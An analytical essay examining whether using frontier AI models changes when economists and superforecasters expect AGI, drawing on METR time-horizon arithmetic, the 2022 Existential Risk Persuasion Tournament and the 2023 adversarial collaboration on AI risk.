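# Does using frontier AI models change when economists and superforecasters expect AGI?

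## The claim and how it could be tested

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give either a median year, by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level, or a set of probabilities by certain dates. Most of the attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Surveys word this definition differently, so a date is hard to interpret without the wording used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of a 50 percent chance of "HLMI" (high-level machine intelligence, a concept close to AGI) by 2047. It adds that AI experts know the systems well but have no track record at predicting AGI.

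Researchers also put the question to outsiders, people who forecast AI without building it or specialising in it. Economists are an obvious choice because they study how earlier technologies affected jobs and growth. Superforecasters are generalists who were exceptionally accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Both groups have tended to expect less from AI, or to expect it later, than AI specialists do. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a lower chance of arriving by any given date than the specialists did. Joel Becker, who left economics and now works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, complained in *Economists, mobilize* that talking to economists about AI was like landing at Heathrow in March 2020 in mask and gloves while his family laughed. The profession has shifted since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reported that over 200 economists,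 including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed a statement in July 2026 about how little anyone can predict about AI's effects.

One explanation for the lag is that outsiders had not used frontier models, the most capable systems in existence at a given date. These models often require a subscription, and the free products that most people used first were weaker. The exposure hypothesis is that outsiders' timelines were long for this reason and would shorten if they got hands-on exposure by using frontier models themselves. The idea is attractive because it doesn't assume that anyone reasoned badly, and because subscriptions start at about $20 a month.

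The hypothesis is about when forecasters expect AGI. People often confuse this with how dangerous forecasters think AI will be and how much they think it will change the economy, but these beliefs can change separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists explained their modest growth forecasts by pointing to energy and chip supply, the years it takes to build a power plant, ageing populations, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed country. An economist with all of these views could spend a month using the best model on the market and become convinced that AGI is close without changing their growth forecast.

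### Who makes the claim

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made an early version of this claim, which Willison (2023) quoted. When he polled his audiences, nearly everyone had used the free version of ChatGPT, but almost no one used GPT-4, then the best model. He thought OpenAI's decision to make the "bad" AI free was leading people to miss "why AI seems like such a huge deal" to the few who used advanced systems.

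The economist Tyler Cowen made the case to other economists. In Marginal Revolution's *o1 pro* (2025), he recommended paying $200 a month for what was then OpenAI's top model and reported that he could hardly think of an economics question it would fail, unless he contrived one. In *How to use AI for writing*, Appel (2025) summarised Cowen's view of what it takes to understand AI, which included access to the best systems and a sense of how fast they improve. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 438* (2025) that he had built a predator-prey simulation in five minutes with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He predicted, in the paraphrase of *Silent Sirens* (2026), that by the summer of 2026 people who worked with frontier AI and people who did not would barely recognise each other's economic reality.

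The bluntest popular statement of the claim is *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, told readers that the free version of AI tools was "over a year behind" what subscribers had, and that judging AI by it was like judging smartphones by a flip phone. Shumer wrote that anyone who still thought progress had stalled had not used the current models, had a motive for playing them down, or was relying on an experience from 2024.

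Critics disputed both the facts and the logic of this claim. Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* denied that free versions lag by a year and held that they give a fair idea of where AI stands. *Something big is being sold*, a personal blog post, objected that if every sceptic is dismissed as someone who has not bought the right product, no sceptic can count as evidence against the claim. That is a reasonable objection to Shumer's essay, but it is less of a problem for the exposure hypothesis, which could be tested by giving sceptics the product and seeing whether they change when they expect AGI.

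The proponents rarely mention a date for AGI. Mollick wrote about why people are unimpressed by AI, Clark about two populations drifting apart, and Shumer mostly about jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came closest in a post on AGI timelines on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025). He suggested that some people are too pessimistic partly because they have not tried the smartest models "in the domains that they're most competent in". But in the same post, he said his own experience had made him expect AGI later.

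### Karpathy's two gaps

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former senior director of AI at Tesla, gave the most careful version of the claim in a social media post in April 2026. He said people were talking past one another about what AI can do because of two gaps in what they had seen.

One gap is between old or free models and current paid ones. Many people tried the free ChatGPT at some point, saw it make things up, and formed a lasting opinion from that. Others formed their view from viral clips of ChatGPT's voice mode failing at simple questions. The clips are real but misleading, because most people would assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. Willison (2026) explained that voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, which gives April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff when asked.

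The other gap is between everyday questions and technical work, and a subscription does not close it. Recent gains have been largest in programming, mathematics and research. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy attributes this partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works best when a computer can check the result, as it can by running tests on code but cannot for an essay or a piece of advice. Karpathy also says that businesses pay more for technical work, so AI companies put most of their people on it. As a result, a voice assistant can "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's top coding model can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base on its own.

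This second gap makes the hypothesis harder to test. Asking people in a survey whether they use AI would not reveal either gap, and asking whether they pay for it would reveal only one. An economist who buys the most expensive plan and uses it to tidy up referee reports sees the frontier model do the kind of task on which it has improved least. The same is plausibly true of superforecasters, because a lot of forecasting consists of searching for information and writing up a rationale. Economists who write code to analyse data are better placed to notice the improvement.

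A December 2024 blog post shows how an economist's view of AI can depend on which model he uses. Cowen had challenged readers to stump o1, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, on economics. Scott Sumner, a monetary economist, tried this on Econlib but couldn't find o1, so he used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. He asked it what happens to the quantity of oil consumed and produced if the price rises and the market stays in equilibrium. The answer depends on why the price rose, since both quantities rise if demand went up and fall if supply shrank. GPT-4o mini answered that consumption fell and production rose, which is impossible in equilibrium, and it kept to that answer despite several hints. Sumner took this as a sign that AIs memorise well but understand little. Readers then put the question to o1, which got it right (one of them timed it at 16 seconds), and Sumner added an update conceding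 the point.

Up to this point the episode fits the exposure hypothesis, but Sumner had also examined an essay on inflation that o1 had written for Cowen. He found it full of "empty clichés" and wrote that o1 "is not a good economist", a verdict he did not withdraw. Seeing the better model corrected his view of one question but did not change his broader verdict in economics, the field he knows best. He said he was already "highly impressed" by AI in other fields. He gave no date for AGI before or after, so the episode shows that he had a false impression of AI's current ability, but not whether his timeline changed.

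### From a better impression to an earlier date

Using a frontier model changes how good a person thinks AI is now. Their forecast of when AGI will arrive also depends on how fast they think AI is improving and how good they think it would have to be to count as AGI.

METR's time horizon gives a scale on which to work this through. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. Suppose that a forecaster thinks the present horizon is *H*, that AGI needs a horizon of *R*, and that the horizon doubles every *D* years. The forecaster then expects to wait

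*D* × log₂(*R* / *H*) years.

As an illustration, suppose someone believes that the best AI can handle five-minute tasks, then tries a frontier model on real work and raises the estimate to three hours. That is a 36-fold increase, or about 5.2 doublings. If this person assumes that the length of task AI can handle doubles every seven months, their expected date for AGI becomes about 3 years earlier. If they assume it doubles every five years, the date becomes about 26 years earlier. Suppose also that AGI must handle tasks that take 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The expected wait then falls from 6.4 years to 3.4 with the seven-month doubling, and from 55 years to 29 with the five-year doubling.

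*METR time horizons now 10x year* recounts that METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's more recent fit, for the period after 2023, is about 129 days. At that pace, the same correction amounts to less than two years. The five-year figure still holds for someone who thinks AI improves slowly. Three hours is also no longer the frontier. METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and since May 2026 it has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

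So the same surprise changes the forecast little for someone who already believes in fast progress and a great deal for someone who believes in slow progress. The second person should also revise their estimate of the pace. If the five-minute impression was about right for the model they last tried, and they tried it two years ago, there have been 5.2 doublings since then, or one about every four and a half months. Replacing the five-year doubling time in the formula with that pace cuts the wait from 55 years to a little over two, and most of the change now comes from the pace. People can learn the pace from repeated use but not from one afternoon with a chatbot, which is presumably why Cowen put the rate of improvement on his list.

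A sceptic can accept the evidence and still keep their original date by raising the required level, *R*. If *R* stays fixed, its value has no effect on how far the date moves in the formula. But a forecaster who sees an AI perform at the three-hour level, and decides that AGI requires a level 36 times higher than they had supposed, ends up with the date they started with. They may be acting in bad faith, or they may have learned something about what AGI requires. METR cautions that its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear scoring, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that an AI could automate all jobs. A forecaster may therefore accept the three-hour result and reply that AGI needs something the scale doesn't measure.

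Patel's case is of this kind. He had spent, by his estimate, over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do jobs for his podcast, such as cleaning up transcripts and picking clips. He rated them 5 out of 10, and the experience "extended" his timelines. He found that the models did not get better at his work the way an employee does, because each session starts afresh. He then made learning on the job one of his requirements, and put even odds on AI doing it as well as a human by 2032. Karpathy is another awkward case, because few people have more hands-on exposure. In October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he still thought AGI was about a decade away and called his own timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" next to many public predictions. His post on the two gaps, six months later, was about what AI could do at the time, which is compatible with almost any date for AGI.

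The first step can also fail, because using AI does not always give people a more accurate impression of it. In a 2025 experiment cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), experienced software developers expected AI tools to speed them up by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed they had gained about 20 percent, but the tools had slowed them down by 19 percent. Users can also reach different conclusions about the same model. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, Cowen thought it met his bar for AGI, while the critic Gary Marcus replied in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* that within a day other users had posted examples of its failures at arithmetic.

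### Other reasons for a link between use and short timelines

If a survey found that heavy users of frontier models expect AGI sooner than light users do, that would be consistent with the exposure hypothesis, but also with several more ordinary explanations.

The most obvious alternative explanation is a selection effect, in which people who already expect rapid progress choose to use AI more. Shumer had spent six years building and investing in AI companies before the models of early 2026 shocked him. He is a heavy user with short timelines, but it would be odd to conclude that he was a heavy user before he expected rapid progress.

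Shared news could also explain a change in forecasts. People who follow AI tend to use it, and they also hear about the same releases and test results, which can change a forecast on their own. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra described guessing that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, then having to reconsider when an estimate of about 12 hours appeared for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year. She reconsidered because of a published measurement, which anyone could have read without using the model. News can also lengthen timelines, even while people keep using AI. In 2025, AEI, a Washington think tank, noted that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from March 2030 to November 2032 within months.

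Age and occupation could also confound the results. Younger people may take up new software sooner and also expect faster change, in which case a survey that ignores age will overstate the software's effect. Occupation is the more serious worry because of Karpathy's second gap. Programmers see the models at their best, but they also work with colleagues who talk about AGI and read the same newsletters, and any of these could explain why a programmer has short timelines.

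Economists' accounts of changing their minds leave much of this open. The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* describes how Alex Imas, who was sceptical when ChatGPT first appeared, changed his mind in late 2024 when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step. He began to think of "an industrial revolution-scale event". Others changed their minds after Claude Code. These accounts deserve some weight because the economists moved in the predicted direction when a better model came out. But they may have been reacting to news of the release rather than to using the model, and Imas revised his view of how much AI will change the economy, which is a different question from when AGI will arrive.

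The gap between outsiders and specialists might also have little to do with which AI models they use. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, argued that superforecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Alternatively, the specialists may be wrong, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting lists this among the weaknesses of expert surveys. In either case, the gap would remain even if outsiders used frontier models heavily.

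### What would count as a test

Some studies have had sceptics debate people who expect AGI soon, but these test the effect of argument rather than of use. Listeners can discount an argument as someone else's claim, especially when the speaker works for an AI company. People who use a model see for themselves how well it does a task they know how to judge. Shumer made the same distinction when he told readers to spend an hour a day with AI: "Not passively reading about it. Using it." Arguments also tend to cover many questions at once, including how fast AI improves, what AGI requires and whether it will be dangerous, while use bears most directly on how good AI is now. Whether a sceptic changes their mind after weeks of debate therefore neither supports nor refutes the exposure hypothesis, because the sceptic may never have used a frontier model.

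A closer test is to survey people repeatedly as they gain experience with AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) asked participants in three waves how much they expected AI to influence their work over the next two to five years. The average answers on an 8-point scale were 6.2, 6.1 and 5.9, so expectations did not rise as participants gained experience. This does not isolate the effect of use, because we don't know what the same people would have answered without the experience. The question was also about their own work rather than when AGI will arrive.

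The ideal test is a randomised experiment. A few hundred economists and superforecasters would each give probabilities of AGI by several dates, under one fixed definition. A lottery would then give some of them a current frontier model and the rest an older or free one. On average, this would balance the groups in age, occupation and the tendency to choose frontier models. Everyone would forecast again on the same later day, so news would reach all the groups alike, and any remaining difference between them would be due to the model.

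Testing both of Karpathy's gaps requires a second lottery, which would assign people to use their model on either everyday questions or technical work, making four groups in all. Those who have never run a coding tool would get help. If Karpathy is right, people who use a frontier model for technical work should change their minds most, and those who use one for everyday questions should change theirs much less. A fifth group could read a good report on what frontier models can do but not use one, which would show whether hands-on use matters.

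The experimenters should also ask about each step in the argument: how long a task AI can do now, how fast that length is growing, and what would count as AGI. Without those answers, a null result would be impossible to interpret. Forecasters might keep their dates because the model didn't impress them, or because it did and they adopted a stricter definition of AGI, and each explanation would count against a different step. Questions about danger and economic growth should be on separate lines of the form. AI specialists should give forecasts on the same days, since the hypothesis is meant to explain the gap between their forecasts and those of outsiders. If outsiders' dates start 20 years later than the specialists' and frontier access brings them two years closer, exposure explains a tenth of the gap.

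Finally, the experimenters have to say in advance how much use is enough. When Patel reported that a hundred hours had lengthened his timelines, Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, blamed a "Skill Issue", to be expected "with only 100 hours of tinkering". Miessler may be right, but Shumer's recommendation of an hour a day for six months comes to only about 180 hours. If the threshold can rise whenever someone reaches it and stays unconvinced, no experiment can settle the question.

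## The 2022 tournament, held just before ChatGPT

Much of what people say about superforecasters and AI is based on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and the tournament's 59 questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Its superforecasters expected AGI later than its AI specialists did, and months of argument barely changed either group's view of how dangerous AI is. Forecasts closed on 31 October, 30 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the tournament recorded what outsiders believed before most people had used a capable chatbot.

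### Who took part and what they did

The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up the forecasts on biological risks, counts 89 as superforecasters, which leaves 80 experts. The institute's posts on AI reverse the two numbers, but Williams's count must be right because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, and 33 in biology, nuclear weapons or climate. The tournament's "expert" forecasts of AGI therefore sometimes include people from other fields.

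Neither group was a random sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. The commenters also noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The invitation asked for at least three hours a week for three to four months and offered $2,000 to $10,000. Experts who accepted those terms and stayed to the end were probably more worried about long-run risks than their colleagues.

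*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, the merged teams saw one another's forecasts and discussions, and everyone could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

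The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasion. For questions about 2024 and 2030, it promised prizes for accurate forecasts once the answers were known. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, so for later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted each other's forecasts and earned more the closer they came. This gave them a reason to learn what the other side thought, though not to agree with it. The institute also offered prizes for good written rationales.

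### When AGI would arrive

The tournament asked about dates in two ways. One question was how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. The other was in which year a single "advanced AI" system would meet four criteria. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an account written with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

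| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Year of "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine answered the other, compared with about 30 superforecasters. One person changing their mind can shift the median of five answers a lot, so I put little weight on the 9 percent for 2030.

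The full group of experts is also small, with 12 to 15 people, but its forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are almost the same as the smaller group's, which makes the gap between experts and superforecasters more credible. Superforecasters thought AGI was less than half as likely to arrive by 2050 as the experts did. For 2100, the gap was 10 or 12 percentage points, and both groups thought AGI was more likely than not to have arrived by then.

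The forecasts depended heavily on how AGI was defined. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute surveyed the participants again, defining AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly as that would. Superforecasters gave this a 13 percent chance by 2070. The superforecasters who responded had earlier given a higher chance, 21 percent, that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. AI experts gave a 20 percent chance by 2070 under the new definition, only 7 points more than the superforecasters.

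The survey did not reward accuracy or include discussion, and some answers contradict each other. For instance, the superforecasters' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year was 3.8 percent by 2070 but 3 percent by 2100, even though the later period includes the earlier one.

ChatGPT came out while this survey was under way. Comparing answers from before and after its release might have shown whether it changed anyone's timeline, but Hadshar gives only one median per group for the whole period. The survey also used a new definition, so its forecasts can't be compared with the tournament's.

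Hadshar reports how the spread of forecasts changed during the tournament, but not each group's opening median. Among superforecasters, the standard deviation fell by 38 percent for the year of advanced AI and by 42 percent for the Bostrom question, so they came to agree more with one another about dates. Among AI experts, it rose by 35 percent and 207 percent respectively, though the group was so small that one or two large revisions could have caused this. These figures don't show whether superforecasters moved towards the experts, and the two groups' medians for advanced AI were still 14 years apart at the end.

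### How dangerous AI would be

The groups disagreed far more about danger. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as AI reducing the population below 5,000. Hadshar reports that superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 percent and AI experts at 12 percent. For extinction, the figures were 0.38 percent and 3 percent. These medians come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, many more than answered the questions on dates.

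Later dates for AGI could explain lower estimates of risk, because AI that arrives later has less time to do harm before 2100. The survey after the tournament allows a rough check. Among those who took it, superforecasters had put extinction by 2100 at 0.225 percent and AI experts at 2 percent, a ninefold difference. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they answered 1 percent and 6 percent, a sixfold difference. So even if using frontier models had convinced every superforecaster that AGI would arrive by 2070, most of the disagreement about danger would probably have remained.

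The tournament is best known for failing to bring the views of superforecasters and experts closer together, a finding that mainly concerns risk. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) report "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the largest disagreement over AI. They single out the question of why superforecasters were "so unmoved" by the experts' much higher estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that even among the most active participants, few changed their minds.

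*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast for decades. In support, it notes that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

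Participants offered more mundane explanations for the disagreement. One, commenting on the institute's announcement, wrote that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that a comment thread was adequate and had wanted to set up calls. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, doubts that poor engagement explains the disagreement. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he cites a follow-up study with 22 participants who understood each other's arguments well but still converged very little.

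Whichever explanation is right, participants exchanged forecasts and written arguments, and no stage of the tournament gave them an AI system to try. The result is good evidence that exchanging arguments in this way changes few minds about AI risk. It neither supports nor refutes the exposure hypothesis, because the tournament tested only argument.

### What participants could have used

In 2022, outsiders could not simply buy a subscription to every frontier model. In their written rationales, the teams mentioned GPT-3, LaMDA, DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Gato. Anyone in a supported country could sign up for GPT-3, OpenAI's text model. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which generate images, opened to the public during the tournament. But Google let only a limited number of outsiders try LaMDA, its conversational model, and DeepMind had not released Gato, a single model trained on varied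 tasks such as playing games and captioning images. Most participants could know LaMDA and Gato only from papers, demonstrations and news reports.

Neither Hadshar's accounts of the AI forecasts nor the institute's announcement gives figures on which systems participants had used. The institute did ask about other kinds of experience. For example, 44 percent of experts and 11 percent of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk. Similar figures for AI use would allow a comparison of heavy and light users within each group. Comparing superforecasters with AI experts is no substitute, because the way the institute recruited them meant that the two groups also differed in how worried they were to begin with.

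Participants' recollections are mixed. One superforecaster who expected more from AI wrote that many others had dismissed recent progress as another round of hype, and that there seemed to be no way to get them to look closely enough. This is roughly what the exposure hypothesis predicts. Another participant complained instead that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

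The rationales suggest that many sceptics knew about the new models but did not think they settled the matter. One team explained that its members with short timelines were projecting forward from the impressive models of the past year or two, while the others took a longer view, in which people have made overoptimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years. Using GPT-3 for an evening would have shown both groups what it could do, but they would still have disagreed about how much a few years of progress should count against that record.

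80,000 Hours' review *Shrinking AGI timelines* discounts the superforecasters' dates partly because they came before ChatGPT, which caused many people to shorten their timelines. That is a good reason to treat the forecasts as out of date, especially since superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* later gave a median year of 2047 for AGI, under a different definition and assuming it arrives this century. But it doesn't show that using ChatGPT changed people's timelines, because they could also have been reacting to the huge amount of news coverage.

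### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (this count apparently treats each date as a separate question). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. The first three rows are benchmarks that test AI models on competition mathematics, exam questions across many subjects and understanding long texts.

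| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the AI experts had used more capable systems, the difference between the groups is in the direction the exposure hypothesis predicts. But the experts gave AI less than a one-in-eleven chance of a gold medal by 2025, and it reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Their familiarity with AI did not prevent a large underestimate, so lack of exposure could account for at most the difference between the two groups' errors. The four outcomes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all of them depended on language models improving faster than expected, and a group that underestimated that improvement would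 be wrong about all four.

Using the AI of 2022 also probably would not have helped with the Olympiad question. GPT-3 was poor at mathematics, and a superforecaster who tested it on a few competition problems might reasonably have forecast less than 2.3 percent. To expect gold within three years, a forecaster would have needed to foresee how quickly the models would improve.

Forecasts of spending show the same problem. Hadshar reports that superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while experts expected $60 million. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the figure had already reached $60 million in 2023. The superforecasters' long-run forecasts implied that spending would grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, and the experts' by 6 to 20 percent. Epoch's range, extrapolated from past trends, was 34 to 91 percent.

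Epoch's model of when AI will be able to transform the economy gave a median year of 2036 with its default inputs. Hadshar replaced the inputs on spending and algorithmic progress with the tournament's forecasts, and the median became 2065 with the superforecasters' figures and 2052 with the experts'. Spending growth made the most difference. Neither group endorsed the model, and both gave longer timelines when asked directly, but the exercise shows that a forecaster can arrive at a late date without misjudging what AI can do today.

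Some of the teams' reasons for expecting spending to level off had little to do with AI's abilities. One team noted that training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years, and another thought that the days of "easy money" might be over. Some forecasters doubted that spending more on training would bring in much profit. Using the models could have changed that last view by showing them a product that people would pay for, but they would not have learned much from it about interest rates or past training costs.

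Another possible explanation for the superforecasters' larger errors on AI is that they expect less of new technologies than specialists do. On two climate questions, both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and climate experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and climate experts 0.60 million. Two questions are thin evidence for a general habit, but such a habit would explain the results in both fields, whereas lack of exposure to frontier models would explain only the AI errors.

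Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as assuming no change or extending the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with forecasters' views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the scores give little reason to trust either side's estimates of catastrophe or extinction by 2100. This comparison doesn't show whether the people who did best on the AI questions also expected AGI sooner. The next group of questions, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, resolves in 2030.

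## The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried experts

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the case for worrying about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a study solely about AI, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, starting weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would change their minds. In March 2024, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two sides' views had barely changed after eight weeks of debate.

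The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent during the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of these were superforecasters and two were experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent, and found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then through a wider search. Because the institute chose people for their opposing views and their ability to explain them, neither group was typical of superforecasters or of AI experts.

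Participants were paid by the hour and agreed to spend three to ten hours a week on the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics had more to read, starting with *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions in which they could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

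Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would be expected to change either group's forecast of AI risk the most. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, which gave participants much more direct contact than the tournament's comment threads had.

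### How the forecasts changed

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the world population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
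| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, so the sceptics did not clearly become more worried. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The groups also disagreed about less severe disasters. The sceptics' median forecast for AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years was 1 percent, and the concerned group's was 32 percent.

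Even the small fall in the concerned group's risk forecasts had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts gave a political reason, which was that regulators and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously in the weeks after GPT-4 came out. One of them went from 60 percent to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Since the reaction to GPT-4 lowered these people's risk forecasts, they could have come to expect AGI sooner over the same weeks without it showing in those forecasts.

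The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The first report had described the change as "mild convergence". According to the 2025 abstract, on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, neither group changed its long-term risk estimates.

### How much of the dispute was about timing

Rosenberg and colleagues report the probability that powerful AI arrives by 2100, but not a median year for its arrival. The groups agreed on this probability, with the median sceptic giving 90 percent and the median concerned participant 88 percent. Powerful AI meant AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. It would count as having arrived if over 60 percent of a standing panel of US economists agreed that it had.

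This agreement is compatible with very different timelines, since someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both give it a 90 percent chance by 2100. The sceptics did not consider powerful AI far-fetched, but the study doesn't show how much later than the concerned group they expected it.

The institute did ask for the year when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". The sceptics expected powerful AI this century, so most of this 405-year gap must come from what they thought would happen after it arrived.

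The sceptics explained in written rationales and three follow-up calls why they expected such a long delay. Some thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought AI would need strong physical abilities to gain power over resources, which would take longer to develop than cognitive ones. The sceptics also gave a 20.4 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent in the concerned group. Trying a better chatbot would not directly answer any of these objections, because they concern what AI would need beyond cognitive ability, or whether people would choose to use it.

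A survey about outcomes over the next thousand years shows more directly how the groups differed on timing. It covered extinction and also less extreme disasters, such as AI halving the human population or reducing average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. These are the median probabilities that at least one such disaster would happen in each period:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
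| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than their total because each is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagreed less when they considered a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, but these two changes have different effects. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the final medians were about 20 percentage points apart, and the concerned group's was 167 times the sceptics'. Including the milder disasters over the same period widens the gap to 27 points but cuts the ratio to less than 5. Extending the period to 3023 then narrows the gap to 10 points and the ratio to 1.3. So timing explains a lot of the disagreement in percentage points, while much of the ratio comes from how bad an outcome has to be to count.

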